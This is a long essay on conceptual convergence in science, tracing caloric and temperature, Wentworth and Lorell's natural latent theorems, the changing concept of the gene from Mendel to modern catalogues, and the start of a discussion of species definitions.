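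Scientists could confuse the two quantities for so long because the heat a body takes in at a steady temperature equals the entropy it gains multiplied by its absolute temperature. Between the freezing and boiling points of water, absolute temperature rises only from 273 to 373 kelvins. In the mixing example, the two measures disagree by about 10%. Caloric was therefore a tolerable summary over the range in which people had used it, but it failed when engineers and physicists put it to more demanding uses. The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts this pattern. A defender of natural abstractions can add that physicists replaced the blend with two distinct quantities rather than another blend.

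### Whether the fluid did any work

Selective realists need to know whether the idea of caloric helped to produce these results. Psillos (1994, conclusions reproduced on PhilArchive) argued that it did not, because physicists can derive the laws of calorimetry, sudden compression and Carnot's engines from thermodynamics, which has no such fluid. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2002), Chang replied that beliefs about a material caloric were central to the theory's successes.

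The speed of sound partly supports each of them. Laplace's correction needs only the fact that air warms up when squeezed quickly, which experimenters already knew. As Callendar points out, Laplace's proof that 1.41 is a ratio of heat capacities follows from the definitions, so it holds whatever heat is. But caloric let Laplace explain the warming when nobody could yet explain it by the motion of particles. His wider theory of gases did need caloric, because it attributed pressure to the repulsion between caloric particles. The Victorian historian of science Whewell wrote that this theory rested entirely on heat being material.

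The caloric theory's most precise success was its agreement with a measurement that turned out to be wrong. Laplace calculated that the heat capacity of air, the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree, should fall as pressure rises. If the pressure rises from 740 to 1,000 millimetres of mercury, his formula reduces the heat capacity from 0.267 calories to 0.245. François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard had measured exactly those two values in 1813. Forty years later Victor Regnault showed that the heat capacity of air hardly depends on pressure, so both the measurement and Laplace's prediction were wrong. The faulty measurement also discouraged Carnot from adopting the simple law for the work of an engine that his own reasoning suggested.

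This example supports Psillos, because the claim that relied most on caloric turned out to be false, while the claims that barely needed it lasted. It also shows that a claim can agree with the data of its time by accident, so historians should be cautious about any single success.

Votsis and Schurz defend a middle position. They argue that the kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, kept the structure of the caloric explanations. In both theories, adding heat to a body increases an outward push, which increases its volume. The theories do match here, but the match is very slight, since almost any theory of expansion would share it. Latent heat is a more impressive example of continuity. Black's followers could not say how heat became latent, but physicists kept the quantity and later explained it as the energy needed to loosen the bonds between molecules.

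Scholars also dispute how firmly the theory's founders believed in the fluid. Lavoisier found the effects of heat hard to conceive without it, but he and Laplace wrote in 1780 that they would "not decide at all" between a fluid and motion. Black told his students that he could not fully define heat. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical evidence can settle what Black and Lavoisier thought. Settling this would show which beliefs they held cautiously, but even those beliefs may have guided their work.

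Chang also denies that a claim's survival is a reason to think it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Psillos answers that a realist must first show continuity and then argue separately that truth best explains it. An argument for convergence requires only the continuity and some reason to think it was not mere habit.

### How physicists redefined temperature

How hot something feels depends on more than its temperature. A block of metal and a block of wood left outside overnight are at the same temperature, but the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that nobody had the concept of temperature until thermometers let people separate it from the other causes of feeling hot or cold. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer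 in summer than in winter, although it feels cooler. In 1710 someone blew air from a bellows onto a thermometer and found that the reading did not change.

At this stage, temperature was whatever a thermometer measured, subject to two rules. Heat flows from the higher temperature to the lower, and bodies left in contact reach the same temperature. The readings were partly arbitrary because mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different proportions as they warm. Gases agreed with one another much better. John Dalton and Joseph Gay-Lussac found in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction for the same rise in temperature. But Chang warns, according to NYU lecture notes on his history of the thermometer, that this agreement does not make a gas's volume a linear function of temperature.

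William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's principle to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. The work an ideal engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures it runs between, so the engine can be used to define them. In 1848 Kelvin proposed a scale on which a unit of heat yields the same work for every degree it falls. On that scale, cooling from 300 to 150 modern kelvins and cooling from 150 to 75 would be equal drops, and absolute zero would be infinitely far down. In 1854 he switched to the modern rule, under which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other.

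The kinetic theory gave temperature a physical meaning. In 1857 Clausius argued that the absolute temperature of a gas is proportional to the average energy of its molecules' movement from place to place. In modern notation,

average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT,

where m is a molecule's mass, v its speed, T the temperature and k a constant of nature. James Clerk Maxwell then proved that when two gases mix, collisions tend to equalise this average. This explained why a thermometer works.

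But the definition does not hold everywhere. Even at absolute zero the electrons in a piece of copper move so fast that the formula would put them above 30,000 kelvins. Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical account of entropy led to a more general definition. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a body could have while looking the same from outside, and one divided by the temperature is the entropy a body gains per joule of added energy:

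1/T = ΔS/ΔE.

If a joule of heat passes from a body at 400 kelvins to one at 300, the first loses 0.0025 joules per kelvin of entropy and the second gains 0.0033. The total rises, so heat is overwhelmingly likely to flow that way. The definition also applies to systems without moving molecules, such as the magnetic directions of the nuclei in a crystal. These nuclei can hold only a limited amount of energy, and near that limit, adding more reduces their entropy. Their temperature is then negative, although they would give heat to any body at a positive temperature.

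Norsen concludes that physicists had one concept throughout and kept learning more about it. On his view, a concept means the things it applies to, including their undiscovered properties, and a definition is only a summary suited to what people know at the time. This view makes it rather easy to claim continuity, since any change of definition can count as a discovery. Instruments provide stronger evidence, because a good eighteenth-century mercury thermometer still tracks the modern quantity, and a physicist can calculate its errors.

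### Quantities that every adequate model must contain

Physicists wanted to keep temperature, and did, when they moved from the fluid theory of heat to the kinetic theory and then to statistical mechanics. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether physicists had to keep it. For two observations, X₁ and X₂, they define two conditions on a latent variable L.

- **Mediation:** L accounts for everything the observations have in common. For someone who knows L, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
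- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out L. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In the main example, X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Either part is enough to determine the temperature, and the chaotic motion of the molecules makes the two parts independent once the temperature is known.

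Their first theorem is that if M satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, then M determines R. The proof is short.

1. Fix a value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, because each depends on only one of the observations.
3. But both of them equal R, so R is independent of itself. That is possible only if R has a single value, since otherwise knowing R would tell you something about R.
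4. So each value of M goes with exactly one value of R.

In the second theorem, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but neither knows the other's. Alice can be certain that Bob's variable, whatever it is, determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the first theorem, since Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. Someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by hearing X₁ again, so mediation holds trivially. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, X₁ must determine her variable. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ must determine her variable too, which makes it redundant.

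The theorems determine what information a natural latent contains but not how people express it. They guarantee only that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. Kelvin's temperature scales of 1848 and 1854 therefore count as the same latent variable, and so does the energy per gram of a gas if it depends only on temperature. The theorems don't explain why physicists prefer one version to another. Physicists prefer temperature to energy per gram because bodies left in contact reach the same temperature but not necessarily the same energy per gram.

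Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why Bob might use the quantity. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a learner with little memory has reason to store it and nothing else. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so a learner who cannot rely on any single observation has reason to track it. These expectations about efficient learners are plausible, but the theorems do not prove them.

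### Two examples with bits

Suppose two people each receive a card with two binary digits. One fair coin flip decides the first digit on both cards, and a separate flip for each card decides its second digit.

The shared digit is a natural latent. You can read it from either card, and once you know it, the rest of one card doesn't help you predict the other. Bob is free to use the shared digit alone, the whole first card or all three coins as his latent variable, but each of these determines the shared digit. If he used only the second digit of the first card, he could not explain why the first digits always match.

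Now suppose each card has a single digit, 0 or 1, and the second is a copy of the first with errors in 10% of cases. The cards still have a lot in common, but no quantity can be read with certainty from both. All four combinations of digits sometimes occur, so a function of one card can always equal a function of the other only if both functions are constant.

Alice might take the first card as the true digit and the second as a faulty copy, while Bob does the reverse. A third person might suppose that both cards are copies of a hidden original, each with errors in about 5.3% of cases. All three models predict the cards perfectly. But someone who knows Bob's digit is still uncertain about Alice's by

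−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. The exact guarantee fails.

Wentworth and Lorell have an approximate version for such cases. Given M, the remaining uncertainty about R is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that bound is 0 + 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits, which is too loose to be much use.

More observations solve the problem. Suppose we split eighteen independent copies of a hidden digit, each with a 10% error rate, into two groups of nine. The majority in a group is wrong less than once in a thousand times, and seeing one group leaves less than 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The same principle applies to temperature. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air contains about 25 million billion molecules, enough to fix the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Ten molecules would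 fix it only to within about a quarter of its value. So the theorem applies almost perfectly to a roomful of gas but hardly at all to a few molecules.

### Applying the theorems to a change of theory

Neither the caloric theory nor the early kinetic theory came with a probability for every observation, so applying the theorems takes some reconstruction. A believer in caloric would not have accepted the molecules' velocities as data, but both sides accepted thermometer readings. Let X₁ be a long series of readings at one end of a closed room and X₂ a series at the other end. Each side had to explain why the two series agree. Caloric theorists said that free caloric spreads out evenly, and kinetic theorists said that collisions share out energy evenly. By the first theorem, anything that fully explains the agreement must determine the temperature.

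The same reasoning applies to part of what survived of the caloric theory. When hot and cold water mix in a well-insulated vessel, we can calculate the heat exchanged from what happened to either the hot or the cold water alone. The heat exchanged is therefore redundant, so any model that fully explains how the records of the hot and cold water are connected must determine it. The theorem does not require such a model to treat heat as a fluid.

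Schurz's theorem, which gave a counterpart for "rich in phlogiston", also assumes that both theories make the old theory's successful predictions. Real successor theories agree with their predecessors only in part. For example, the caloric and kinetic theories disagreed about friction and about how much heat an engine passes on. But Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Small disagreements about these also matter little, because we can treat them as another source of error.

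The guarantee covers only quantities that the shared observations reveal, and before a theory changes, nobody knows for certain which observations will remain shared. A physicist in 1820 might have counted the heat capacity of air at different pressures among the secure results. The readings of two thermometers in a quiet room were a much safer choice, because many people had compared thermometers for many purposes.

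The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same pieces. In the example of the two cards that share a digit, Bob could regroup the four digits without losing any data, putting the two matching digits in one pile and the two unrelated ones in the other. The piles are independent, so Bob needs no latent variable and doesn't have to have the concept of a shared digit.

Scientists have occasionally made changes of this kind. Newtonian physicists could divide the world into what is happening here and what is happening elsewhere at the same moment. In relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so they divide events differently. The change from caloric to molecules did not alter the pieces, since supporters of both theories dealt with the same rooms, vessels and thermometers. This helps explain why temperature carried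 over so easily, but it also means the case cannot show what happens to a concept when the pieces change.

### Renormalisation

Physicists have another reason to expect large-scale quantities to outlast theories of small-scale things. Renormalisation, in the form Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s, is a method for calculating how the description of a system changes as one looks at it more coarsely. Most details shrink away, and a few quantities remain.

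The simplest illustration is the averaging of random effects. If a quantity varies independently from molecule to molecule, we can measure each molecule's deviation from the average, combine the molecules in pairs by adding their deviations and dividing by √2, then combine the pairs in the same way, and so on. At each step, the spread of the deviations stays the same, their lopsidedness shrinks by a factor of √2, and the measure of how often extreme values occur gets twice as close to its standard value. After twenty steps, which combine about a million molecules, the lopsidedness is about a thousandth of what it was. By then, the combined deviations for two very different kinds of molecule with the same spread are almost indistinguishable.

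Wilson's method does the same for molecules that interact, where the calculation is much harder. It explains why materials with almost nothing in common at the scale of atoms can behave identically. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference in their densities shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the remaining temperature gap. The magnetism of certain crystals fades with the same power.

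Some philosophers of physics, including Porter Williams and James Fraser, have drawn the realist conclusion that if a theory's large-scale content hardly depends on what happens at very small scales, new discoveries about those scales should leave that content intact. This argument also supports the natural abstraction hypothesis and complements the theorems in which Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent must carry over if there is one. Renormalisation explains why many physical systems have only a few such quantities.

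Laura Ruetsche, another philosopher of physics, has challenged the inference. Physicists who use renormalisation vary the small-scale details within a space of theories they have already defined, and show that the large-scale results barely change. The theory that eventually replaces the current one may lie outside that space, and physicists cannot use the calculation to find out whether it will. If it does, the calculation gives no reason to expect the large-scale results to carry over.

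The history of heat shows that Ruetsche's worry is realistic. A physicist in 1800 could have varied the forces between caloric particles forever without arriving at the kinetic theory. Temperature still carried over to the kinetic theory, so a quantity can survive a move outside the old space of theories. But one case gives little idea of how often this happens, and renormalisation did not guarantee it in advance. The natural latent theorems are less vulnerable to her objection because they allow Bob's theory to take any form, as long as it explains the shared observations and divides them in the same way.

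### The four questions for caloric and temperature

Physicists dropped the word "caloric", though "calorie" and "calorimeter" are still in use. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what people would now say if physicists had kept the word, and points out that dropping a term can hide continuity just as keeping one can hide a break. If Callendar's proposal to keep it had caught on, textbooks might describe caloric as a leading example of a quantity that survived, though scientists had once mistaken it for a fluid.

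"Caloric" has no single referent in modern physics. It corresponded to energy in a calorimeter and to entropy in an ideal engine, and nothing has all the properties that Lavoisier gave it. "Temperature" very probably referred to the same property in 1750 as it does today, although people then could say little about it beyond how to measure it.

Physicists kept many of the relations between measured quantities from the caloric period, including those for heat capacity, latent heat, the speed of sound and the efficiency of an ideal engine. The rule that the total quantity of heat never changes now holds only in special conditions. For temperature, physicists also kept the rules that heat flows from hot to cold and that bodies in contact reach the same temperature.

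A modern physicist can calculate how much caloric Black would have found in a pail of melting ice, or how much Carnot would have said passed through his engine, but she has to use a different quantity for each. She cannot calculate the total caloric in a body as Lavoisier understood it, but she can calculate the temperature of almost anything that has reached equilibrium and contains enough molecules, and she constantly needs temperature for her own work.

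## Judging a concept that changed under the same word: the gene

Physicists kept the word "temperature" and very probably the property it referred to. Biologists have used the word "gene" since 1909 but have changed its meaning several times. Two biologists today can agree on the sequence of a stretch of DNA and still disagree about whether it contains one gene, two or none. The question is whether a single abstraction survived along with the word.

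### From factors to enzymes

Gregor Mendel bred pea plants that differed in pairs of traits, such as yellow and green seeds. Crosses between pure yellow and pure green lines gave only yellow seeds, but when the plants grown from those seeds fertilised themselves, about a quarter of their seeds were green. In 1865 Mendel explained such patterns by "factors" in the reproductive cells. As later geneticists read him, a plant has two copies of each factor and passes on one of them at random. Mendel could not see the factors but inferred one pair of them for each pair of traits that followed the pattern.

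After three botanists reported the same patterns in 1900, the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen named the factors "genes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene* quotes his 1909 description of the gene as "completely free of any hypothesis" about where it is or what it consists of. Johannsen distrusted talk of genes "for" a particular trait. In 1923 he still believed that organisms also had a "great central something" that nobody had managed to divide into factors.

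Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students, who worked on fruit flies, gave genes a location. Chromosomes come in matching pairs, and the two members of a pair swap stretches when eggs and sperm form, a process called recombination. The further apart two genes are, the more often recombination separates them. If 1% of the offspring have a new combination of two traits, the genes for those traits are one unit apart on Morgan's map. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used this method to place six genes in a line. The fly's genes fell into four linked groups, one for each of its four pairs of chromosomes.

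Morgan's group identified a gene by the difference a change in it made. The "white" gene is the one in which a certain change turns a fly's red eyes white. It does not produce an eye colour by itself, because many genes affect eye colour. Morgan said in his Nobel lecture that it made no difference to his experiments whether genes were hypothetical units or material particles.

Geneticists counted genes by crossing mutants with each other. Suppose two strains of fly both have pale eyes, and in each the defect shows only when a fly inherits it from both parents. If the offspring of a cross have normal eyes, each strain has supplied the working gene that the other lacked, so the defects are in two different genes. If they have pale eyes, the defects are in the same gene. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum found a more chemical way to count genes when they showed in bread mould that each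 gene controls the production of one enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction.

Portin (2002), in *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene*, points out that the classical gene was at once the smallest unit of inheritance, recombination, mutation and function. Evidence that these were not all the same unit began to appear at about the time Beadle and Tatum published. In 1940 and 1941, the geneticists Oliver and Lewis found that recombination occasionally separated fruit fly mutations that the crossing test had assigned to the same gene.

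### Benzer's experiments on a virus

By the early 1950s biologists had good evidence that genes consist of DNA, a long molecule built from pairs of units called nucleotides. To find out how the parts of a gene are arranged, they had to detect the extremely rare recombination between mutations very close together. Seymour Benzer, at Purdue University, found a way to do this with T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. He described his first results in *Fine Structure of a Genetic Region in Bacteriophage* (1955).

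Ordinary T4 multiplies in two strains of the bacterium, called B and K. Viruses with a mutation in a small region named rII multiply in B but not in K. Benzer let two different mutants multiply together in B and then put their offspring on K, where only a virus with no defect could grow. A single recombinant therefore stood out among a great many mutants. The test was sensitive enough to separate mutations in neighbouring nucleotides.

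Benzer (1959), in *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, used this method to test whether the parts of the region lie in a line. He compared the mutants to flawed tape recordings of the same music. An editor can splice two flawed tapes into a good one only if the flaws do not overlap. A pack of cards is different because the cards have no fixed neighbours, and a single flaw never covers two of them.

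1. Benzer screened about 2,000 mutants and kept 145 that never changed back to the normal form. A virus that changed back by itself would have looked like a recombinant. The stable mutants were also more likely to have large defects, which he needed because only large defects overlap.
2. He crossed the mutants in pairs and recorded only whether any normal virus appeared.
3. He then looked for an order that would fit a line. If defects are segments of a line and we list them by where they begin, each one overlaps an unbroken run of those that follow it and none after that. Benzer found such an order for a first group of 19 mutants. If the results had been random, the chance of finding one would have been about one in 10¹⁷.
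4. All 145 mutants fitted on a single line, although he could not rule out a branch.

This showed how the parts were arranged but not how many functions they served. To find out, Benzer infected K with two mutants at once. The mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Any A mutant could multiply together with any B mutant, because each supplied what the other lacked, but two mutants from the same group could not. As a control, he put both defects into one virus and added a normal virus, and this pair always multiplied. On the map, all the group A mutations lay to the left of a certain point and all the group B mutations lay to its right.

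The two tests could give opposite results for the same pair of mutants. Mutations r164 and r638 lay so close together that recombination hardly ever separated them, but the two mutants could multiply together in K because they had lost different functions. Mutations r164 and r168 recombined readily in B, but the two mutants could not multiply together in K.

Benzer therefore replaced the gene with three units. The cistron is a stretch with a single function, the recon is the smallest piece that recombination can exchange, and the muton is the smallest piece whose alteration produces a mutant. According to the encyclopedia, he called "gene" a "dirty word". *Bacteriophage T4 and Our Present Concept of the Gene* (Doermann, 1971) reports that Benzer eventually mapped more than 2,400 mutants to 308 separate sites within the two cistrons. Two of those sites accounted for about half of the roughly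 1,600 spontaneous mutations, while many others had turned up only once or twice. From the numbers of these rare sites, he calculated that at least 120 more remained to be found. A function therefore depended on a stretch with hundreds of parts, any one of which could mutate by itself.

The three concepts soon became two. Charles Yanofsky's group, working on a bacterial enzyme, showed that the recon and the muton are each a single pair of nucleotides. This is some of the best evidence for convergence in the history of genetics, because recombination and mutation are different processes that geneticists measured in different ways, yet both led to a unit chemists had already found by taking DNA apart.

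The cistron had no such simple counterpart. In 1961 Francis Crick and three colleagues used the start of Benzer's B cistron to show that cells read DNA three nucleotides at a time from a fixed starting point. Adding one or two nucleotides shifted every later group of three and destroyed the cistron's function. Adding three close together usually did little harm, because the original grouping resumed after the third. An added nucleotide in cistron A had no effect on cistron B, so B had to have its own starting point.

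One mutant, r1589, had lost the end of A and the beginning of B, but the rest of B still worked. In this mutant, adding or removing a single nucleotide in what remained of A destroyed B's function, and a second change of the opposite kind restored it, because the cell now read the remains of the two cistrons as one. The boundary between the cistrons was real, but it depended on where reading began, and the deletion had moved it.

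### One stretch and many products

By the early 1960s biologists had a new rule for counting genes. One gene was a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into one messenger RNA, from which it builds one protein chain. Portin lists the discoveries that have contradicted this rule since about 1970.

- **Repeated genes.** The genes for the RNA in ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, sit in a row. Cells copy each one separately, but organisms usually inherit the whole row as a unit.
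- **Split genes.** In 1977 biologists found that the coding parts of many genes, the exons, are separated by stretches that cells cut out of the RNA before using it. By joining different exons, a cell can make several proteins from one gene. This is alternative splicing.
- **Overlapping genes.** The sequence GATGGCC contains GAT and GGC, which code for aspartic acid and glycine. Read from the second letter, it contains ATG and GCC, which code for methionine and alanine. Some viruses use the same stretch in both ways.
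- **Editing.** Some cells change letters in the RNA, so that the protein no longer matches the DNA.
- **Antibody genes.** White blood cells build these by joining segments that lie far apart in the DNA a person inherits.

In the 1980s biologists guessed that humans have between 50,000 and 100,000 genes. The Human Genome Project's 2001 estimate was 30,000 to 40,000, according to *GENCODE*, a paper on the main international catalogue of human genes, which is also called GENCODE. The catalogue's fiftieth release came out in June 2026 (GENCODE, 2026). The table compares the catalogue's current figures with those of its sixteenth release.

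| | Release 16 | Release 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding genes | 20,387 | 19,442 |
| Long non-coding RNA genes | 13,220 | 35,885 |
| Small non-coding RNA genes | 9,173 | 7,608 |
| Pseudogenes | 13,419 | 14,702 |
| All entries, including a few other kinds | 56,563 | 78,733 |
| Protein-coding transcripts | 81,626 | 278,455 |

A non-coding RNA gene is one whose final product is RNA instead of protein. A pseudogene resembles a working gene but has usually lost its function. A transcript is one version of the RNA that cells make from a gene. Counting only genes for proteins gives 19,442 human genes. Adding the RNA genes gives 62,935, and counting everything in the catalogue gives 78,733. Even the first figure depends on a decision to leave out 665 "readthrough" genes, where cells copy straight through from one gene into its neighbour.

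The number of protein-coding genes changed by only 5% between the two releases, while the average number of transcripts per gene rose from 4 to 14. Many of these transcripts are incomplete, and nobody has shown that each one produces a useful protein. Still, the stability of the gene count suggests that the protein-coding gene is a better summary than any list of its products. *CHESS 3*, which describes a rival catalogue, provides similar evidence. It compares three catalogues whose totals for protein-coding genes differ by about 2%, while the largest total for protein-coding transcripts is 71% above the smallest. Part of that gap exists because GENCODE includes kinds of transcript that the others leave out.

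Gene catalogues with similar totals can still differ on which genes they include. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, compared GENCODE with two other reference sets. Together the three list 21,871 protein-coding genes, but they differ on 2,603 of them, almost one in eight. The teams behind the catalogues have settled the status of another 249 genes since 2018, but they did so partly by working together, so their agreement is weak evidence of what independent teams would have found.

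RNA genes are more contentious. Sandwalk (2025), a blog that often criticises claims about the genome, complained that a research paper cited GENCODE for the claim that humans have more long non-coding RNA genes than protein-coding ones, without mentioning that the number of these RNA genes is disputed. Cells copy a lot of DNA into RNA, and much of that RNA may do nothing. A biologist who calls every reliably copied stretch of DNA a gene will count far more genes than one who requires the RNA to be useful to the organism. More sequencing will not settle this, because the two biologists are counting different things.

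To accommodate these discoveries, Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a gene is the union of the stretches of DNA that encode a coherent set of functional products, even if the products overlap. The definition handles alternative splicing well, because several proteins built from shared exons count as products of one gene. But it depends on what counts as "functional" and "coherent", which is disputed.

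### Five readings of the history

Philip Kitcher, who argued that "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen on some occasions and to nothing on others, similarly thinks that "gene" picks out different stretches of DNA depending on what the speaker is trying to do. Morgan's word referred to whatever recombination separates when he measured a map distance, and to something closer to a cistron when he asked whether two mutations affected the same function. He had no reason to distinguish the two, so by the standards of his time he was not confused. The account fits Benzer's results well, but it makes continuity too easy to claim, since a word can always refer to something if its reference may change from one sentence to the next.

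Kenneth Waters argues that molecular biologists share a single concept of the gene. On his account, a gene is always a gene *for* a particular sequence in a particular product, at some stage of the process that leads from DNA to protein. If the product is the first RNA copy, the gene includes the stretches that the cell later cuts out. If the product is the finished protein, the gene consists only of the exons that the cell used to make it. This explains why biologists rarely misunderstand each other, since the context usually makes the product clear. But the question "how many genes are there?" has no answer until someone specifies the product. Alternative splicing creates a further difficulty, because other molecules in the cell help determine which exons end up in the product.

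Lenny Moss thinks that the word "gene" covers two concepts, which he calls Gene-P and Gene-D, and that confusing them does harm. A Gene-P is defined by its effect on a trait, whatever its sequence. "The gene for cystic fibrosis" is a Gene-P, since hundreds of different mutations can cause the disease. A Gene-D is defined by its sequence, whatever trait results. The stretch of DNA where those mutations occur is a Gene-D that codes for a channel that lets chloride through cell membranes, and what the channel does for the body depends on the organ. Someone who confuses the two concepts may come to think that a piece of DNA contains a trait in miniature. Moss's distinction seems right, and it divides the history neatly, because Morgan's genes were Gene-Ps and GENCODE's are Gene-Ds.

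Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, distinguish three concepts. The instrumental gene is the unit geneticists use to predict inheritance. The nominal gene is a stretch of DNA that has a name in the databases, often because it looks like the genes in older textbooks. The postgenomic gene is whatever collection of DNA sequences a cell draws on to make a given product, however scattered they are. The nominal gene lets two laboratories know they are working on the same stretch of DNA. But their agreement can come from using the same naming system, and such agreement is not evidence that the stretch is a unit in nature.

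Brigandt (2006), in *Scientific Practice, Conceptual Change, and the Nature of Concepts*, tries to explain why such changes can be rational. He gives a scientific concept three components: what it refers to, the inferences it supports, and the goal scientists pursue with it. The goal sets the standard for judging changes in the other two. Brigandt's main example is homology, the relation between a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper. Anatomists in the early nineteenth century recognised the same structure in different species by its position and how it develops in the embryo. After Darwin, biologists defined homology by descent from a common ancestor because this definition better served the goal they already had for the concept.

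The theory explains both why the concept of the gene changed and why it still varies between fields. Morgan's group wanted to predict what offspring would inherit, and could do so while treating a gene as a point on a map. Molecular biologists wanted to explain how a cell makes its products, so they needed a gene to be a stretch of DNA with a beginning and an end. Evolutionary biologists who track how common a gene is in a population still don't need those boundaries. This supports the convergent abstraction hypothesis, according to which learners with the same aims reach the same concepts. But a historian can justify any change afterwards by describing the goal narrowly enough, so the historian needs evidence of what scientists wanted before they redefined the word.

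Vagueness also helped researchers at times. *Conceptual Change*, by Gouvêa and Brigandt, describes Evelyn Fox Keller's study of "gene action", a phrase geneticists used from the 1930s. The phrase suggested both the behaviour of a living thing and the chemical activity of an enzyme. Keller argued that this ambiguity let researchers work on the problems they could solve without first settling what a gene was. If she is right, agreement on a word can persist for decades because nobody has had to test whether it stands for one abstraction.

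### Asking biologists

If different aims produce different concepts, biologists in different fields should apply the word "gene" differently. Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004), in *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, tested this with a questionnaire for biological scientists at the University of Sydney. They compared answers across fields, using ideas such as Moss's two genes to decide what differences to look for. They found what they called tentative support for some hypotheses about how fields differ, which is weaker support than the philosophical literature would lead one to expect. The survey covered only one university and recorded how people describe a concept, which may not match how they use it in the laboratory. It is therefore modest evidence for pluralism about genes and leaves open how large the differences are.

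### Which abstraction survived

No single unit does everything Morgan's gene did, so by that standard the gene's history looks like evidence against convergence. But two narrower abstractions have lasted, one coarser than the molecular gene and one finer.

The coarse concept is an inherited difference that causes a difference in a trait. It comes close to being a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. Suppose a pea plant grown from a yellow seed fertilises itself. The plant may or may not carry the hidden green version of the gene. Let X₁ be the colours of twenty of its seeds and X₂ the colours of twenty more. If one batch contains green seeds, the other almost certainly does too.

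- **Mediation:** once we know which two versions the parent has, one batch tells us nothing more about the other, because each seed is a separate draw.
- **Redundancy:** either batch is nearly always enough to work out the parent's versions. A plant that carries the green version has a 3/4 chance of producing a yellow seed each time, so it produces twenty in a row with probability (3/4)²⁰, about 0.3%.

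Any theory that fully explains why the batches match must therefore come very close to determining the parent's versions, even if it contains nothing like DNA. Scientists who bred peas independently would have reason to arrive at Mendel's factors. The argument is much weaker for a trait such as human height, because thousands of inherited differences each have a tiny effect and twenty offspring reveal hardly anything about any one difference.

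The fine abstraction is the pair of nucleotides, where the evidence from mutation, recombination and chemistry agrees.

The functional unit in between is what most people mean by a gene, and it is the weakest candidate. Its boundaries fail the redundancy condition because biologists may draw them in different places depending on whether they look at RNA copies, proteins or the effects of mutations. Biologists agree well enough about most protein-coding genes that three catalogues reach nearly the same total. They disagree most about RNA genes, whose function is least clear. Models trained on raw DNA could offer a separate test of whether these boundaries exist.

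So the case counts against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which every useful scientific concept comes from a discrete set that the world supplies. It supports a weaker version in which only some scales have natural units. After 1909, geneticists used the word "gene" successfully for thirty years before they had to find out which scale it belonged to.

### The four questions for the gene

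Biologists kept the word "gene", although one of the people who did most to explain what genes are wanted to drop it. They have largely forgotten "recon" and "muton", and use "cistron" mainly as a technical synonym for "gene".

Many names for individual genes clearly referred to something real. Morgan's "white" gene, for example, corresponds to a stretch of fruit-fly DNA that biologists have since sequenced. It is less clear whether the general term "gene" did, because nothing in modern biology is the smallest unit of inheritance, recombination, mutation and function all at once.

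Mendel's ratios survived for simple traits, and so did the order of the genes on Morgan's maps. The map distances survived only as a rough guide to physical distance, because recombination is more frequent in some parts of a chromosome than in others. The rule that each gene specifies one enzyme still holds in many cases, but it is no longer considered a law.

A modern geneticist can work out from DNA sequences and recombination rates what Mendel and Morgan would have observed, and how many genes Morgan would have counted among a given set of mutants. She still relies on inherited differences when she traces a disease through a family. But she cannot say how many genes a human has until she knows which definition of "gene" to use.

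## Judging a concept with several lasting definitions: species

Definitions of the gene mostly replaced one another as geneticists learned more, but definitions of species have accumulated. Richard Mayden listed 22 of them in 1997. Wilkins (2006) extended the list to 26 in *Species Concepts in Modern Literature*, and Zachos (2018) counts at least 34 in *(New) Species concepts, species delimitation and the inherent limitations of taxonomy*. By another count, Wilkins finds only seven basic definitions. Yet biologists who disagree about the definition still recognise most of the same species of birds and trees. The case therefore tests whether learners can agree on particular groups without agreeing on what kind of group they are.

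### What counts as one species

Most of the definitions belong to four families.

- **Interbreeding.** A species is a group whose members breed with one another and rarely or never with outsiders. The zoologist Ernst Mayr gave the standard version in 1942, which biologists call the biological species concept.
- **Descent.** A species is the smallest group whose members share a line of descent and a trait that sets them apart from all other organisms. This is one version of the phylogenetic species concept.
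- **Ecological role.** A species is a line of descent with its own way of living, such as a particular food or habitat.
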